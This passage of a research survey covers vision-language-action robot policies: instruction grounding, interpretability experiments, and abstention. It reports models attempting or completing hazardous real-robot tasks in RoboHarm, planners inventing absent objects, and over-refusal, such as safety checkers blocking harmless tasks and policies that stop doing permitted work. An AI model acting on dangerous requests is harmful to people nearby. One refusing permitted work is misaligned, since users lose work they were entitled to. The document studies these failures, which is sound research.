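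OpenVLA's success depends on the instruction, but the model handles changes in wording poorly. Rewording the instruction cut its success rate by nearly half on the Spatial and Goal suites. On Spatial, its training loss on the demonstrated actions was 0.0002 with the original sentence and 2.68 with a rewording, so the typical probability it gave to the correct action token fell from almost 100% to about 7%.

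#### Sentences as labels

These results are consistent with the policy treating each instruction as a label, without working out what it means. It can do this because fine-tuning on LIBERO pairs each task with one fixed sentence. If the image already shows which task to do, the policy may not need the label. Otherwise, it has to recognise which of ten sentences it has received, and an unfamiliar word can make it recognise the wrong one or none. The same policy can therefore work without an instruction in one suite and fail with a reworded one in another.

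Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on its Spatial demonstrations, replacing the instructions with 210 rewordings. Before this training, rewording the instructions lowered performance by 38.0 points; afterwards, the difference was a gain of 2.0 points, within the margin of error. A copy given the same amount of extra training with the original instructions still lost 32.0 points. The policy trained on rewordings also coped with a more conversational style that was absent from its training. When given another task's instruction, it completed the original task in only 2.8% of trials, so it hadn't become robust by ignoring the words.

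Training on more tasks doesn't have the same effect. Kim, Kim and colleagues compared two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one trained on the ten Goal tasks and one on forty tasks. Rewording the instructions lowered their scores by 33.2 and 32.4 points, respectively. Both policies lacked training on several wordings of the same task.

Asking the policy several times in different words doesn't fix the problem either. Li and colleagues gave OpenVLA three rewordings at each step and executed whichever resulting action was closest to the other two. This achieved 53.2% on Spatial, compared with 47.6% for a single rewording and 85.6% for the original sentence. If the policy responds badly to all the rewordings, choosing among its responses can help only a little.

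Varied wording is no cure for the scene shortcut, though, since it adds no new tasks to a scene.

The explanation also does not identify which part of the network fails when a request is reworded. The language model may fail to recognise the task, or it may recognise the task while the action head fails to use that information. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents evidence for the second possibility, from an experiment that changed the network's internal signals while the robot followed a reworded instruction.

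## Experiments inside the network: how the instruction reaches the arm

If $\pi_{0.5}$ reaches for the spot where the butter was in training, it may have failed to find the butter in the image, or it may have found it and moved to the old spot anyway. Changing the scene or the instruction can't distinguish these cases, so researchers also examine and alter the signals inside the network.

One tool is a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a fact such as the requested task from the network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but it may have no effect on the arm. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) could recover the instruction from the internal numbers of all five VLAs they tested, but in four of them the instruction had less influence than the images whenever the scene alone showed what to do.

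To find out whether the network uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and watch what the arm does. One method, patching, copies a signal from one run of the network into another. Grant and colleagues recorded the signals in $\pi_{0.5}$'s vision-language model while it followed a normal instruction, then copied them into runs without an instruction. Success on the Goal suite rose from 6% to 80%, so those signals were enough to convey the task.

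Masking instead stops information from passing between chosen tokens. The layers of these networks pass information by attention, in which each token takes in a weighted mixture of other tokens' contents, and masking sets some of those weights to zero. If the robot then fails, either it needed the blocked information or the change put the network into a state so unlike its training that it stopped working properly.

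### Patching: from an object's name to its location

Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, used patching to trace how $\pi_{0.5}$, MolmoAct2 and a related model called MolmoBot turn a request into a direction of movement. Suppose an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. The researchers copied signals from a second run into this one and measured how far the arm's path shifted towards the banana:

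$$E=\frac{p\cdot r}{r\cdot r}$$

Here $p$ is the change in the arm's path that patching causes, and $r$ is the change in the same scene when the instruction names the banana instead. Both are lists of differences in position along the path. A value of 0 means no shift towards the banana, and 1 means a complete shift.

Researchers can choose the second run to test what a signal represents. If the second run has the banana on the left and an instruction to pick it up, the target is on the left in both runs. Copying a signal for "left" into the first run will then change nothing, while copying a signal for "banana" will send the arm to the right, where the banana is in the first scene.

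In the early layers, the signal at the noun's token behaved like the word "banana". In later layers, the signals at the text tokens behaved like the requested object's location. They redirected the arm even when the two runs had identical instructions and differed only in the objects' positions, so the text tokens must have taken in information from the images. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the image tokens also came to carry the requested object's location. The image tokens in MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot cannot do this because they come before the instruction and cannot receive information from it.

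The action head then picks up the location from a narrow band of layers. In MolmoBot, patching one of the 36 connections between the vision-language model and the action head moved the path more than halfway to the other object. Swann, Papillon and colleagues checked this by training a version with only three of the connections. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated trials, compared with 46.9% for the full model.

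The patching tests cover only the first moment of each trial, with 13 pairs of objects and two possible positions. They also require a policy whose path changes when the request changes, so they show how grounding works when it succeeds but not how often it fails.

### Masking in familiar scenes

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked whole routes in $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA on the unchanged LIBERO tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

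| Model | Blocked route | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | None | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Text to action | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 39.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Between images and text | 77.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Both of the above | 70.5 | 46.0 | 10.5 | 71.5 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Images to action | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | None | 75.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 |
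| OpenVLA | Text to action | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | Between images and text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | Images to action | 44.0 | 32.5 | 16.0 | 1.0 |

The Goal suite is the most informative, because a policy cannot do well there without the instruction. Cutting the direct route from text to action did not lower $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate on this suite, but cutting the exchange between images and text left it at about the one in ten expected from guessing. So the instruction mostly reaches $\pi_{0.5}$'s arm through the image tokens. Since these tokens also carry the effect of the words, the dominance of the route from images to action does not imply a limited role for language in this model, contrary to what Shi and colleagues conclude.

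With both text routes blocked, no instruction can reach the arm. The scores are then within 2.5 points of those that Fang, Feng and colleagues measured for $\pi_{0.5}$ with an empty instruction, except on the Object suite, where blocking the routes gives a score about 11 points lower. This agreement between two very different methods suggests that the masks work roughly as intended.

Results on the Long suite show the weakness of masking. Success was 71.5% with both text routes blocked, but 39% with only one blocked and 0% with only the other blocked. Blocking one route cannot remove more information than blocking both, so these low scores must come partly from disruption of the network. Shi and colleagues warn against equating failures under masking with natural ones.

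OpenVLA fails completely when a mask blocks direct access to the text. Its image tokens, like MolmoAct2's, come before the instruction, so the instruction cannot reach the arm indirectly through them. But the mask also hides the fixed phrases that surround every instruction, and losing those may cause part of the failure.

### Six models and a moved target

In familiar scenes, the arm goes to the same place whether the policy locates the butter or remembers where butter usually stands. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* used altered scenes from the Object suite to distinguish the two. It recorded where the gripper first closed and counted a reach if the gripper closed on the requested object.

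The first experiment used a position test from LIBERO-PRO, which swaps the requested object with another one and leaves the instruction unchanged. Five of the six VLAs almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been in training, although a different object was now there. This doesn't show whether the VLAs were following the scene or the instruction, because either would lead them to the same place.

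In a second test, the researchers therefore left the scene as it was in training but requested another object in it, using that object's own training instruction. They picked scenes in which this object was not at its own training place, so the gripper could go to three different places:

- the place used in the scene's original task, which indicates a scene shortcut;
- the requested object's training place in other scenes, which indicates an instruction shortcut;
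- the requested object itself, which indicates grounding.

The table gives the percentage of trials in which the gripper first closed at each place. SmolVLA and TurboVLA are compact models, and each had 100 or 200 trials per test.

| Model | Swapped objects: training place | Swapped objects: requested object | New request: scene's usual place | New request: object's training place | New request: requested object |
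|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$ | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly take the scene shortcut. The three $\pi$ models respond to the new instruction, but mostly by going to a remembered place. But when Fang, Feng and colleagues also requested a different item in the Object tasks of LIBERO-CF, $\pi_0$ still completed the scene's old task in 45% of trials.

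#### Attention that follows the object

The researchers next measured how much the tokens of the object's name attended to each part of the main camera's image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30% in $\pi_{0.5}$. The same shift occurred in PaliGemma, the vision-language model that all three $\pi$ models start from, but not in $\pi_0$ or $\pi_0$-FAST.

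Averaged over nine moved objects, $\pi_{0.5}$'s attention to the object was 6.4 times its attention to an average part of the image when the instruction named the object, and 1.3 times when the instruction named something else. For the four other models measured, the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.5 when the instruction named the object. The $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST base models already lacked the pattern before fine-tuning on LIBERO, so narrow fine-tuning cannot have removed it.

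In $\pi_{0.5}$, attention followed the object, but the arm usually went to the old place. Like a probe result, attention shows only that a link exists, so the researchers still had to find out whether attention influenced the arm.

### Two routes with opposite effects

An instruction can reach $\pi_{0.5}$'s action head directly or through image tokens that carry information from it. The researchers masked each route in turn and ran 200 trials with swapped objects for each condition. They excluded reaches in two of the five tasks because the moved object stood at another task's familiar target location, so the gripper could have gone there out of habit.

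| Blocked route in $\pi_{0.5}$ | Reaches to the moved object | First closes at its training place | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Through image tokens | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Without the route through the image tokens, $\pi_{0.5}$ never reached the moved object, so it does use its grounding. Without the direct route, it reached the object more than twice as often (104 times, up from 43, if the two omitted tasks are counted). The instruction therefore pulls the arm towards both the object's new position and its old one.

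In the original scenes, blocking the direct route left 199 of 200 reaches intact, in line with Shi and colleagues' results. In a repeat with 250 trials, blocking the image route left 213 reaches intact. Either route is usually enough when both lead to the same place, so ordinary training does little to favor the one that depends on the object's current position.

A further test suggests that the mask helps because it removes the content carried by the direct route, rather than by disrupting a habit in some unspecific way. For the alphabet soup, the researchers left the direct route open but sent another object's instruction along it, while the image tokens still received the right one. First closes at the soup's old place fell from 29 to 9 of 50, and reaches to the soup rose from 21 to 41. Blocking the route had the same effect.

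The routes are not fully separate. The instruction tokens take in information from the images before the action head uses them, and the image tokens may also carry some memory of usual places. In $\pi_0$, blocking the direct route didn't help. The gripper went to the training place in 198 of 200 trials, compared with 197 before.

### Pathway-Separated Guidance

The researchers turned the two masks into a correction called Pathway-Separated Guidance, which requires no further training. At each small step of flow matching, the action head predicts a direction $v$ in which to change the movement. The method also computes the prediction with each route blocked and combines all three:

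$$\tilde v \;=\; v \;+\; a\,\big(v-v_{\text{no image route}}\big)\;-\;b\,\big(v-v_{\text{no direct route}}\big)$$

The method amplifies the image route's contribution, given by the first bracket, and subtracts the direct route's contribution, given by the second. The researchers set $a=5$ and $b=1$. For the image route, they block only the link from object names to the main camera's tokens.

Suppose the butter is now on the left and its old place is on the right. The full prediction is 1.0 to the right. It would be 1.3 to the right without the image route and 0.2 to the right without the direct route. So the image route contributes 0.3 to the left, and the direct route contributes 0.8 to the right. Counting right as positive, the corrected prediction is $1.0+5\times(-0.3)-0.8=-1.3$, or 1.3 to the left.

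Counterfactual Action Guidance, by contrast, amplifies the whole effect of the instruction, so it can also strengthen the pull towards the old place. For the alphabet soup, it cut $\pi_{0.5}$'s reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50. The table compares the success rates, in percent, of the training-free version of Counterfactual Action Guidance and Pathway-Separated Guidance.

| Test | $\pi_{0.5}$ alone | Counterfactual Action Guidance | Pathway-Separated Guidance |
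|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 96.7 | 87.7 | 95.2 |
| Moved objects, Object suite | 16.6 | 16.4 | 40.8 |
| Moved objects, average of three suites | 31.7 | 29.6 | 44.7 |
| Changed request, average of three suites | 29.6 | 32.1 | 34.3 |
| Changed layouts from LIBERO-Plus | 85.8 | 75.9 | 82.5 |
| LIBERO-CF, average of three suites | 12.3 | 17.9 | 18.2 |

The gain is largest when objects have moved, which is the case the diagnosis covers, and small when the request changes. Some of the trials in the table were also used to choose $a$ and $b$. On Object suite trials that shared neither a task nor a starting state with the trials used for that choice, the gain was smaller, but success still roughly doubled, from 13.9% to 28.2%.

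The method can only amplify grounding that exists. In the Object suite, it added no reaches for the moved barbecue sauce, whose name drew no particular attention to the bottle. For items in that suite moved more than 30 centimetres, reaches rose only from 0 to 17 of 246. With $\pi_0$, it produced 6 reaches in 500 trials and no successes. Each action chunk takes about 0.25 seconds to compute instead of 0.16.

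### Memorised movements and general features

Grant and colleagues offer a different account of why arms return to old places. They recorded signals from the action head during one task and copied them into every step of another task in another scene. In 99.6% of 1,968 trials, $\pi_{0.5}$'s movements were closer to those of the recorded task than to those of the requested one. In tests on a real arm, they made the recording and then moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, and the gripper closed at the recorded position in all 50 trials. They conclude that the network stores movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains the policies' fragility.

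The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the researchers copied signals near the end of an 18-layer action head, where the network has probably already settled most of the movement. Even a policy with perfect grounding would repeat an old movement if someone overwrote its signals that late. The test shows how the late layers represent a movement, but not why an undisturbed policy selects the wrong one. The effect was also much weaker in other models. SmolVLA scored 52.1% and GR00T N1.5 57.0% on a measure where 50% means that neither task dominates.

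Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for memorisation without overwriting everything. A single number inside a network usually contributes to many unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a long list of these numbers as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Researchers then check when each feature is active, and strengthen or suppress it to see what the robot does.

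Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found some features that correspond to general motions or meanings and others that correspond to particular memorised training episodes. Altering features changed the robot's behaviour, so at least some of them help cause it. Fine-tuning on small datasets increased memorisation. Larger datasets and knowledge insulation, a training technique that stops the action head's training signal from altering the vision-language model, favoured general features. The effect of larger datasets fits the simulation results in which policies became more robust after training on more varied data.

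However, a feature's label can be misleading. Grant and colleagues point out that if the butter always stood in one place during training, a feature for "butter" and a feature for that place will be active at the same times. Accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the policy will still work. When they averaged a sparse autoencoder's features over the 50 action tokens of $\pi_{0.5}$ and fed the result back into the network, the reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variation in the signals, but success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

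Steering works well for simple properties of a movement. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found internal directions linked to the speed and direction of movement, and used them to adjust the behaviour of $\pi_0$ and OpenVLA without retraining. Changing the intended action can be harder. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) examined a two-armed robot whose policy writes a plan in words before the robot moves. Editing the policy's internal signals reversed the side named in 17 of 21 plans. In those 17 cases, the robot used the originally instructed arm 8 times, stopped 9 times and never reached with the other arm. The written plan was therefore a poor guide to the signals that determined which arm the robot used.

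### Is grounding lost, unused or overridden?

The answer depends on the model. During pretraining on robot data, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST seem to have lost the link between an object's name and its position in the image. The evidence is stronger for $\pi_0$, because the masks also uncovered no useful grounding in it.

$\pi_{0.5}$ retains and uses grounding, since the robot stopped reaching for moved objects when the researchers blocked the image route. However, the direct route usually overrides grounding. This pattern holds for only some objects, and the barbecue sauce is an exception.

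OpenVLA-OFT comes closest to having information that it doesn't use. Probes can recover the instruction from the model, yet the instruction hardly affects where the arm goes on the Object suite. But the probes only show that the model encodes the request. It may not encode the object's location at all, because its name tokens attend to an object almost equally whether the instruction names that object (1.50 times the image average) or another (1.43 times). *Seeing Is Not Reaching* did not run the two masks on this model.

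These differences limit how far a result on one model carries over to another. $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ start from the same vision-language model and were trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations, but the same mask helps only one of them. In MolmoAct2, the image tokens cannot take in the instruction, so Pathway-Separated Guidance would have no such image route to amplify and would need different masks. The finding that the action head takes its information from a few middle-to-late layers is more general. It held in all three models that Swann, Papillon and colleagues patched. A version of $\pi_{0.5}$ restricted to three such layers succeeded in 67 of 100 trials on a real robot, compared with 64 for the original.

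## Experiments with requests that should not be carried out as given

Most of the experiments so far used requests that the robot could carry out. But someone may ask for a bowl that isn't on the table, or for something dangerous. The robot should then decline or ask a question, which researchers call abstention.

Some tests of abstention examine VLAs, and others examine planners, which are language models that write out what a robot should do while other software controls its movements.

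### Unclear requests, infeasible requests and false premises

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) divides requests that call for abstention into eight categories. The table gives an example of each, with the average abstention rate of six models, calculated from the individual counts.

| Group | Category | Example | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | Missing object | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in the scene | 41.3% |
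| Unclear | Ambiguous object | "Move the wooden block", with several blocks | 2.6% |
| Unclear | Too little information | "Move that over there", with nobody pointing | 12.0% |
| Unclear | Personal preference | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 25.0% |
| Infeasible | Physically impossible | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 9.3% |
| Infeasible | Missing ability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 17.9% |
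| Infeasible | Contradictory | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 23.7% |
| False premise | Result already true | "Turn off the monitor", when it is off | 11.6% |

Yeke and colleagues use "false premise" only for requests whose goal is already met. VLA researchers usually use it for any request that assumes something untrue about the scene, such as the presence of an absent object. This report uses the wider sense from here on.

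To build the test, Yeke and colleagues took 1,250 still images from five collections of robotics and first-person images. A language model listed the objects in each image. The researchers then used fixed rules to find opportunities for bad requests, such as two objects of the same type, and templates to turn these into 6,069 instructions. Each of the six models received an image and an instruction and wrote what it would do as the robot, but no robot carried out the actions.

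Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the instructions, and Qwen 3.5 27B least often, on 9.2%. Google's planner for robots, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, abstained on 16.5%. When GPT-5.4 failed to abstain, its most common error was picking one of several possible objects without asking. More reasoning didn't help, as the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of instructions without extra reasoning and 9.8% at the highest setting.

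These low rates partly reflect the prompt, which asked the models how they would complete the task and didn't mention declining. When Yeke and colleagues added an explicit policy on when to abstain, the abstention rate on a sample of 1,000 instructions rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. However, every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The higher rates therefore don't show whether the models became better at spotting bad requests or merely more reluctant to act.

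### Plans with invented objects

When a request should not be carried out as given, a planner that doesn't abstain may invent missing objects or states. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) counted how often language models do this. Each model received a task and a written list of the objects in a simulated home, and had to translate the task into formal goals, such as "soap inside washing machine".

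In one test, the researchers removed an object that the task needed. In another, they replaced the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene, so the task made no sense there. The right answer in both tests was an empty plan. The table shows the percentage of objects in the models' goals that did not exist in the scene, for five of the 12 models in one of the two simulated environments.

| Model | Original scene | Needed object removed | Unrelated scene |
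|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 22.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 7.6 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 22.4 | 36.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

Invented states were much rarer. They accounted for 0.8% of the states in Llama 3.3's goals for the unrelated scenes. As with GPT-5.4 Mini, less reasoning gave a better result in the hardest test. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented 36.0% of the objects in its goals with reasoning on and 18.4% with it off.

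A plan can also be wrong even when everything in it exists. When the task was to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there, one plan had the robot turn on the shower instead. Chakraborty and colleagues' measure doesn't count this as a hallucination, because the shower exists.

Like Yeke and colleagues' test, HEAL covers only written plans. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. The results show how a bad request can get through the planning stage, but not what the arm would do next.

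### Why demonstrations teach a policy always to act

A more basic problem is that VLAs' training data usually contain no examples of declining a request. Jang, Choi and colleagues point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) that each demonstration begins with a task and ends when the demonstrator has completed it. Some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still. VLAs don't hold still by default either, because the action head outputs a chunk of actions for every input and would have to learn the particular chunk that keeps the robot in place.

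The argument from information theory about ignored instructions applies here in an extreme form. Let $m$ be 1 if the demonstrator moves the robot and 0 if not. At the start of every demonstration $m$ is 1, so the instruction $\ell$ cannot tell the policy anything about $m$ beyond what the images $v$ already show:

$$I(m;\ell\mid v)\;\le\; H(m\mid v)\;=\;0$$

The words can help the policy predict which task to do, but not whether to do one.

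Jang and colleagues tested six policies in LIBERO's Goal scene, with 200 slightly different starting arrangements. They counted a trial as a "non-start" only if the gripper stayed within 5 centimetres of its starting position and touched nothing, and no task was complete at the end. None of the trials with an empty instruction was a non-start.

$\pi_{0.5}$ completed one of the scene's ten tasks in 94.0% of these trials, but completed the scored task in only 9.0%. This explains why the same model scored about 10% without instructions in Fang, Feng and colleagues' tests. It was still completing tasks competently, but usually not the right one. Four of the other policies completed some task in 30.5% to 63.0% of trials. SmolVLA did so in only 2.5%, although its gripper went to the stove nearly every time.

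Jang and colleagues gave two versions of GR00T N1.7 impossible instructions such as "paint the cabinet red". Both moved the robot in every trial, and in 61.0% and 73.0% of trials they completed a task that nobody had requested. When the instruction named a different but feasible task in the scene, they completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of trials. The instruction therefore strongly influenced which task the models did but not whether they started.

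### Training policies to reject impossible requests

An obvious remedy is to add the missing examples to the training data. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a policy called IVA (Instruct-Verify-and-Act) on pairs of valid and false-premise instructions. IVA generates text as well as movement. If an instruction has a false premise, it writes a correction or clarification and proposes something it can do instead.

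The *IVA* project page describes training data from nine simulated tasks with 800 episodes each. About 65% of the episodes included a request for something plausible but absent, such as "open the middle block" in a scene with drawers. Another 20% or so included an absurd request, such as "open the top elephant".

In tests, IVA detected 100% of the plausible false premises and 97.78% of the absurd ones. It succeeded at 42.67% of valid requests, compared with 38.67% for LLaRVA, Hsieh and colleagues' baseline model. The training didn't visibly reduce success on valid requests, but each success rate has a margin of error of about eight points, so a small reduction is possible. The training included both types of false premise, so the detection rates don't show whether IVA would recognise a new type.

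Jang and colleagues' own attempt suggests that it might not. They fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 on 200 demonstrations, and in 15% of the training samples they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a vague sentence or random letters, and the movement with holding still. The instruction could now provide up to

$$-0.15\log_2 0.15-0.85\log_2 0.85\;\approx\;0.61\text{ bits}$$

of information about whether to move. In three separate training runs, the resulting policies never completed a task when the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx", and they almost never touched anything. In two of the runs, though, the arm often drifted more than 5 centimetres.

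When asked for an absent object, the same policies moved every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of trials, compared with 63.5% without the special training. They had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like a task, but not tasks that don't fit the scene. IVA probably did better because its training included well-formed requests for absent objects.

#### Remedies without training

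Jang and colleagues also tried a written rule, beginning each instruction with a sentence that told the policy to stay still if it had no task. All six policies still started moving in every trial. On valid requests, the added sentence cut SmolVLA's success from 75.5% to 1.0%. A written rule worked far better for Yeke and colleagues' planners, which can write a refusal and have learned to follow instructions in general. VLAs fine-tuned on a few fixed sentences seem to treat the rule as part of an unfamiliar task label.

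A check outside the policy did better. Before the robot moves, the software computes one action chunk for the instruction and another for an empty instruction. If the two are nearly the same, the instruction has made little difference, so the robot holds still. For five of the six policies, this check kept the arm still in at least 96% of trials without a real task and blocked at most 5% of valid requests.

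For $\pi_{0.5}$, the check blocked 22% of valid requests and let 34% of the "xxx" trials through. One task it often blocked was the one $\pi_{0.5}$ usually does without an instruction, so the two chunks were similar. The check also does not test whether a request makes sense. If "paint the cabinet red" sends the arm towards the cabinet, the words have changed the movement, so the robot goes ahead.

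### Stopping a task already under way

A request can become inappropriate after the robot has started, for example when a child comes near. A separate detector could then stop the robot, or the policy itself could learn to stop. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, tested whether policies trained not to do a task would also abandon it partway through. They let the original OpenVLA-OFT begin the task and then handed control to the retrained policy.

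Some policies never turned on the stove from the usual starting position but turned it on in every trial when they took over midway through the task. A test from the start misses this failure because a policy that stops immediately never reaches the later stages. Other policies left the prohibited task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding, which counts as a success if the researcher checks only whether the robot completed the task.

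As a remedy, Liu, Wang and colleagues take complete demonstrations of the prohibited task and replace the movement at every step with a command to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it is. They train the policy on these examples together with normal demonstrations of the permitted tasks. After a handover, this policy dropped nothing and completed the prohibited task 1.3% of the time on average, compared with 99.7% for the original policy.

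The developers choose the prohibited task in advance, so this policy doesn't determine whether a request is dangerous. The method is also limited to tasks in which holding still is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues checked that it was safe with a scripted hold before training.

### Incapable or cautious?

A robot that doesn't complete a dangerous task may have declined it, or it may have tried and failed. If researchers count only completed tasks, a clumsy robot can look safe. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations by pairing each hazardous task with a harmless one that needs the same movements. In one pair, the harmless task is to put a power bank on a tray, and the hazardous task is to put it on a cooktop. A robot that completes only the harmless task may be cautious, while one that fails at both is probably incapable.

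They fine-tuned four VLAs on 600 demonstrations of six harmless tasks and tested them in simulation on both versions. They also recorded how far each trial got. An "attempt" means the gripper came close to the relevant object, usually within 10 centimetres. A "commit" means the robot reached a position where it was about to complete the task.

Each cell below shows the percentage for the harmless version, then the percentage for the hazardous one. These are averages over the six tasks, calculated from the individual rates.

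| Model | Attempt | Commit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 52.5 / 41.7 | 12.2 / 10.7 | 6.7 / 4.8 |
| VLA-Adapter | 71.0 / 69.0 | 47.5 / 37.8 | 22.5 / 18.8 |
| NORA | 78.3 / 66.3 | 58.5 / 42.0 | 24.5 / 18.7 |
| $\pi_0$ | 83.0 / 76.8 | 56.5 / 51.7 | 31.0 / 26.2 |

OpenVLA-OFT completed only 4.8% of the hazardous tasks, against 26.2% for $\pi_0$, but it completed hardly any of the harmless ones either. The ratio of the hazardous success rate to the harmless one was 0.73 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.84 for $\pi_0$, with the other two models in between. Most of the apparent difference in safety therefore comes from how skilled the models are at completing tasks of either kind.

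The same thing happened during training, as $\pi_0$ became more dangerous simply by getting better at the movement. An early version completed 8% of the trials in a harmless insertion task and 2% in the hazardous version of that task. By the end of training, the rates were 47% and 44%. The policy committed to the hazardous task in 80% of trials and to the harmless one in 78%, so nearly half of the trials that reached this point then failed for mechanical reasons.

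Even the remaining gap between the twins isn't good evidence of caution. The hazardous versions use combinations of objects that the fine-tuning didn't include, and unfamiliar objects can lower a VLA's success even when there is no danger. A second harmless twin with equally unfamiliar objects would help separate the effect of danger from the effect of unfamiliarity.

### RoboHarm: hazardous requests to real robots

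In September 2026, the evaluation group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test of hazardous requests on real hardware. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a setup with two robot arms and five tasks. One task involved violence against a doll, and the other four involved hazards from pressure, electricity, batteries and chemicals. Three models each received every instruction 20 times, making 300 trials.

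GPT-6 Astra and another general-purpose model, Claude Fable 5.1, controlled the arms through software tools, while the VLA MolmoAct2 generated the movements directly. The three produced 22 explicit refusals on safety grounds:

- GPT-6 Astra refused twice, attempted the task in 97 of its 100 trials and completed it in 60.
- Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20 times, attempted the task in the other 80 trials and completed it in 34.
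- MolmoAct2 never refused, since it has no way to do so in words, and completed 6.

Fable 5.1 refused the doll task all 20 times and never refused the other four tasks. Its overall refusal rate of 20% therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of tasks. Without the doll task the rate would have been zero, and with five tasks like it the rate might have been 100%. Repeating the same five instructions more times wouldn't make the figure much more informative.

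MolmoAct2's six completions illustrate the problem that Chen and colleagues describe. Popular AI attributes much of MolmoAct2's low score to its being unable to perform the movements. RoboHarm's five tasks were all hazardous, so there are no harmless versions to show how often each model can complete the same movements.

The general-purpose models may also have overlooked some of the hazards, because several instructions didn't name the danger and the model had to infer it from the objects involved. An attempt therefore doesn't show whether the model recognised the danger and went ahead or failed to recognise it. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found in simulation that Claude models often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a robot, although they nearly always responded safely to written descriptions of the same situations.

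RoboHarm used only one wording per instruction. The surviving documentation doesn't fully establish whether every appliance had power or what all the containers held. The trials are evidence of what the models attempted, but not of how much harm each attempt would have caused.

### The cost of refusing too often

A robot that never moves would complete no hazardous task in RoboHarm and would abstain from every bad request in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, but it would be useless. Liu, Wang and colleagues produced nearly this result when they trained a policy to hold still during the prohibited task without also training it on demonstrations of permitted tasks. The policy almost never completed the prohibited task, but its success on permitted tasks fell to zero. A policy trained on both kinds of data succeeded at 96.9% of permitted tasks on the Spatial suite and 93.1% on the Object suite, close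 to the original policy's 99.2% and 94.2%.

Even a low rate of wrong refusals can matter, because most requests are valid. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests are bad, and a robot refuses 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It refuses 18 bad requests and 49 valid ones, so nearly three-quarters of its refusals are mistakes.

Checks by another AI model have this problem too. Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model to block tasks it classified as dangerous. False alarms were most common for fire hazards, since visible flames could lead the model to block harmless tasks. The word "baby" seems to have had a similar effect. Yet the model never stopped the robot from throwing valuables such as a gold ring into the bin. Hand-written rules about which objects may go together stopped the hazardous tasks without lowering success on the harmless ones, but Chen and colleagues wrote them for a small,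 known set of tasks.

A clarifying question is less disruptive than a refusal because the robot can continue once the user answers. Whether the robot should ask depends on how serious a wrong guess would be. If it picks the wrong one of two clean bowls, the user loses a few seconds, about as long as it takes to answer a question. But the robot should ask before choosing which of two documents to shred.

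## General-purpose AI models in control of robots

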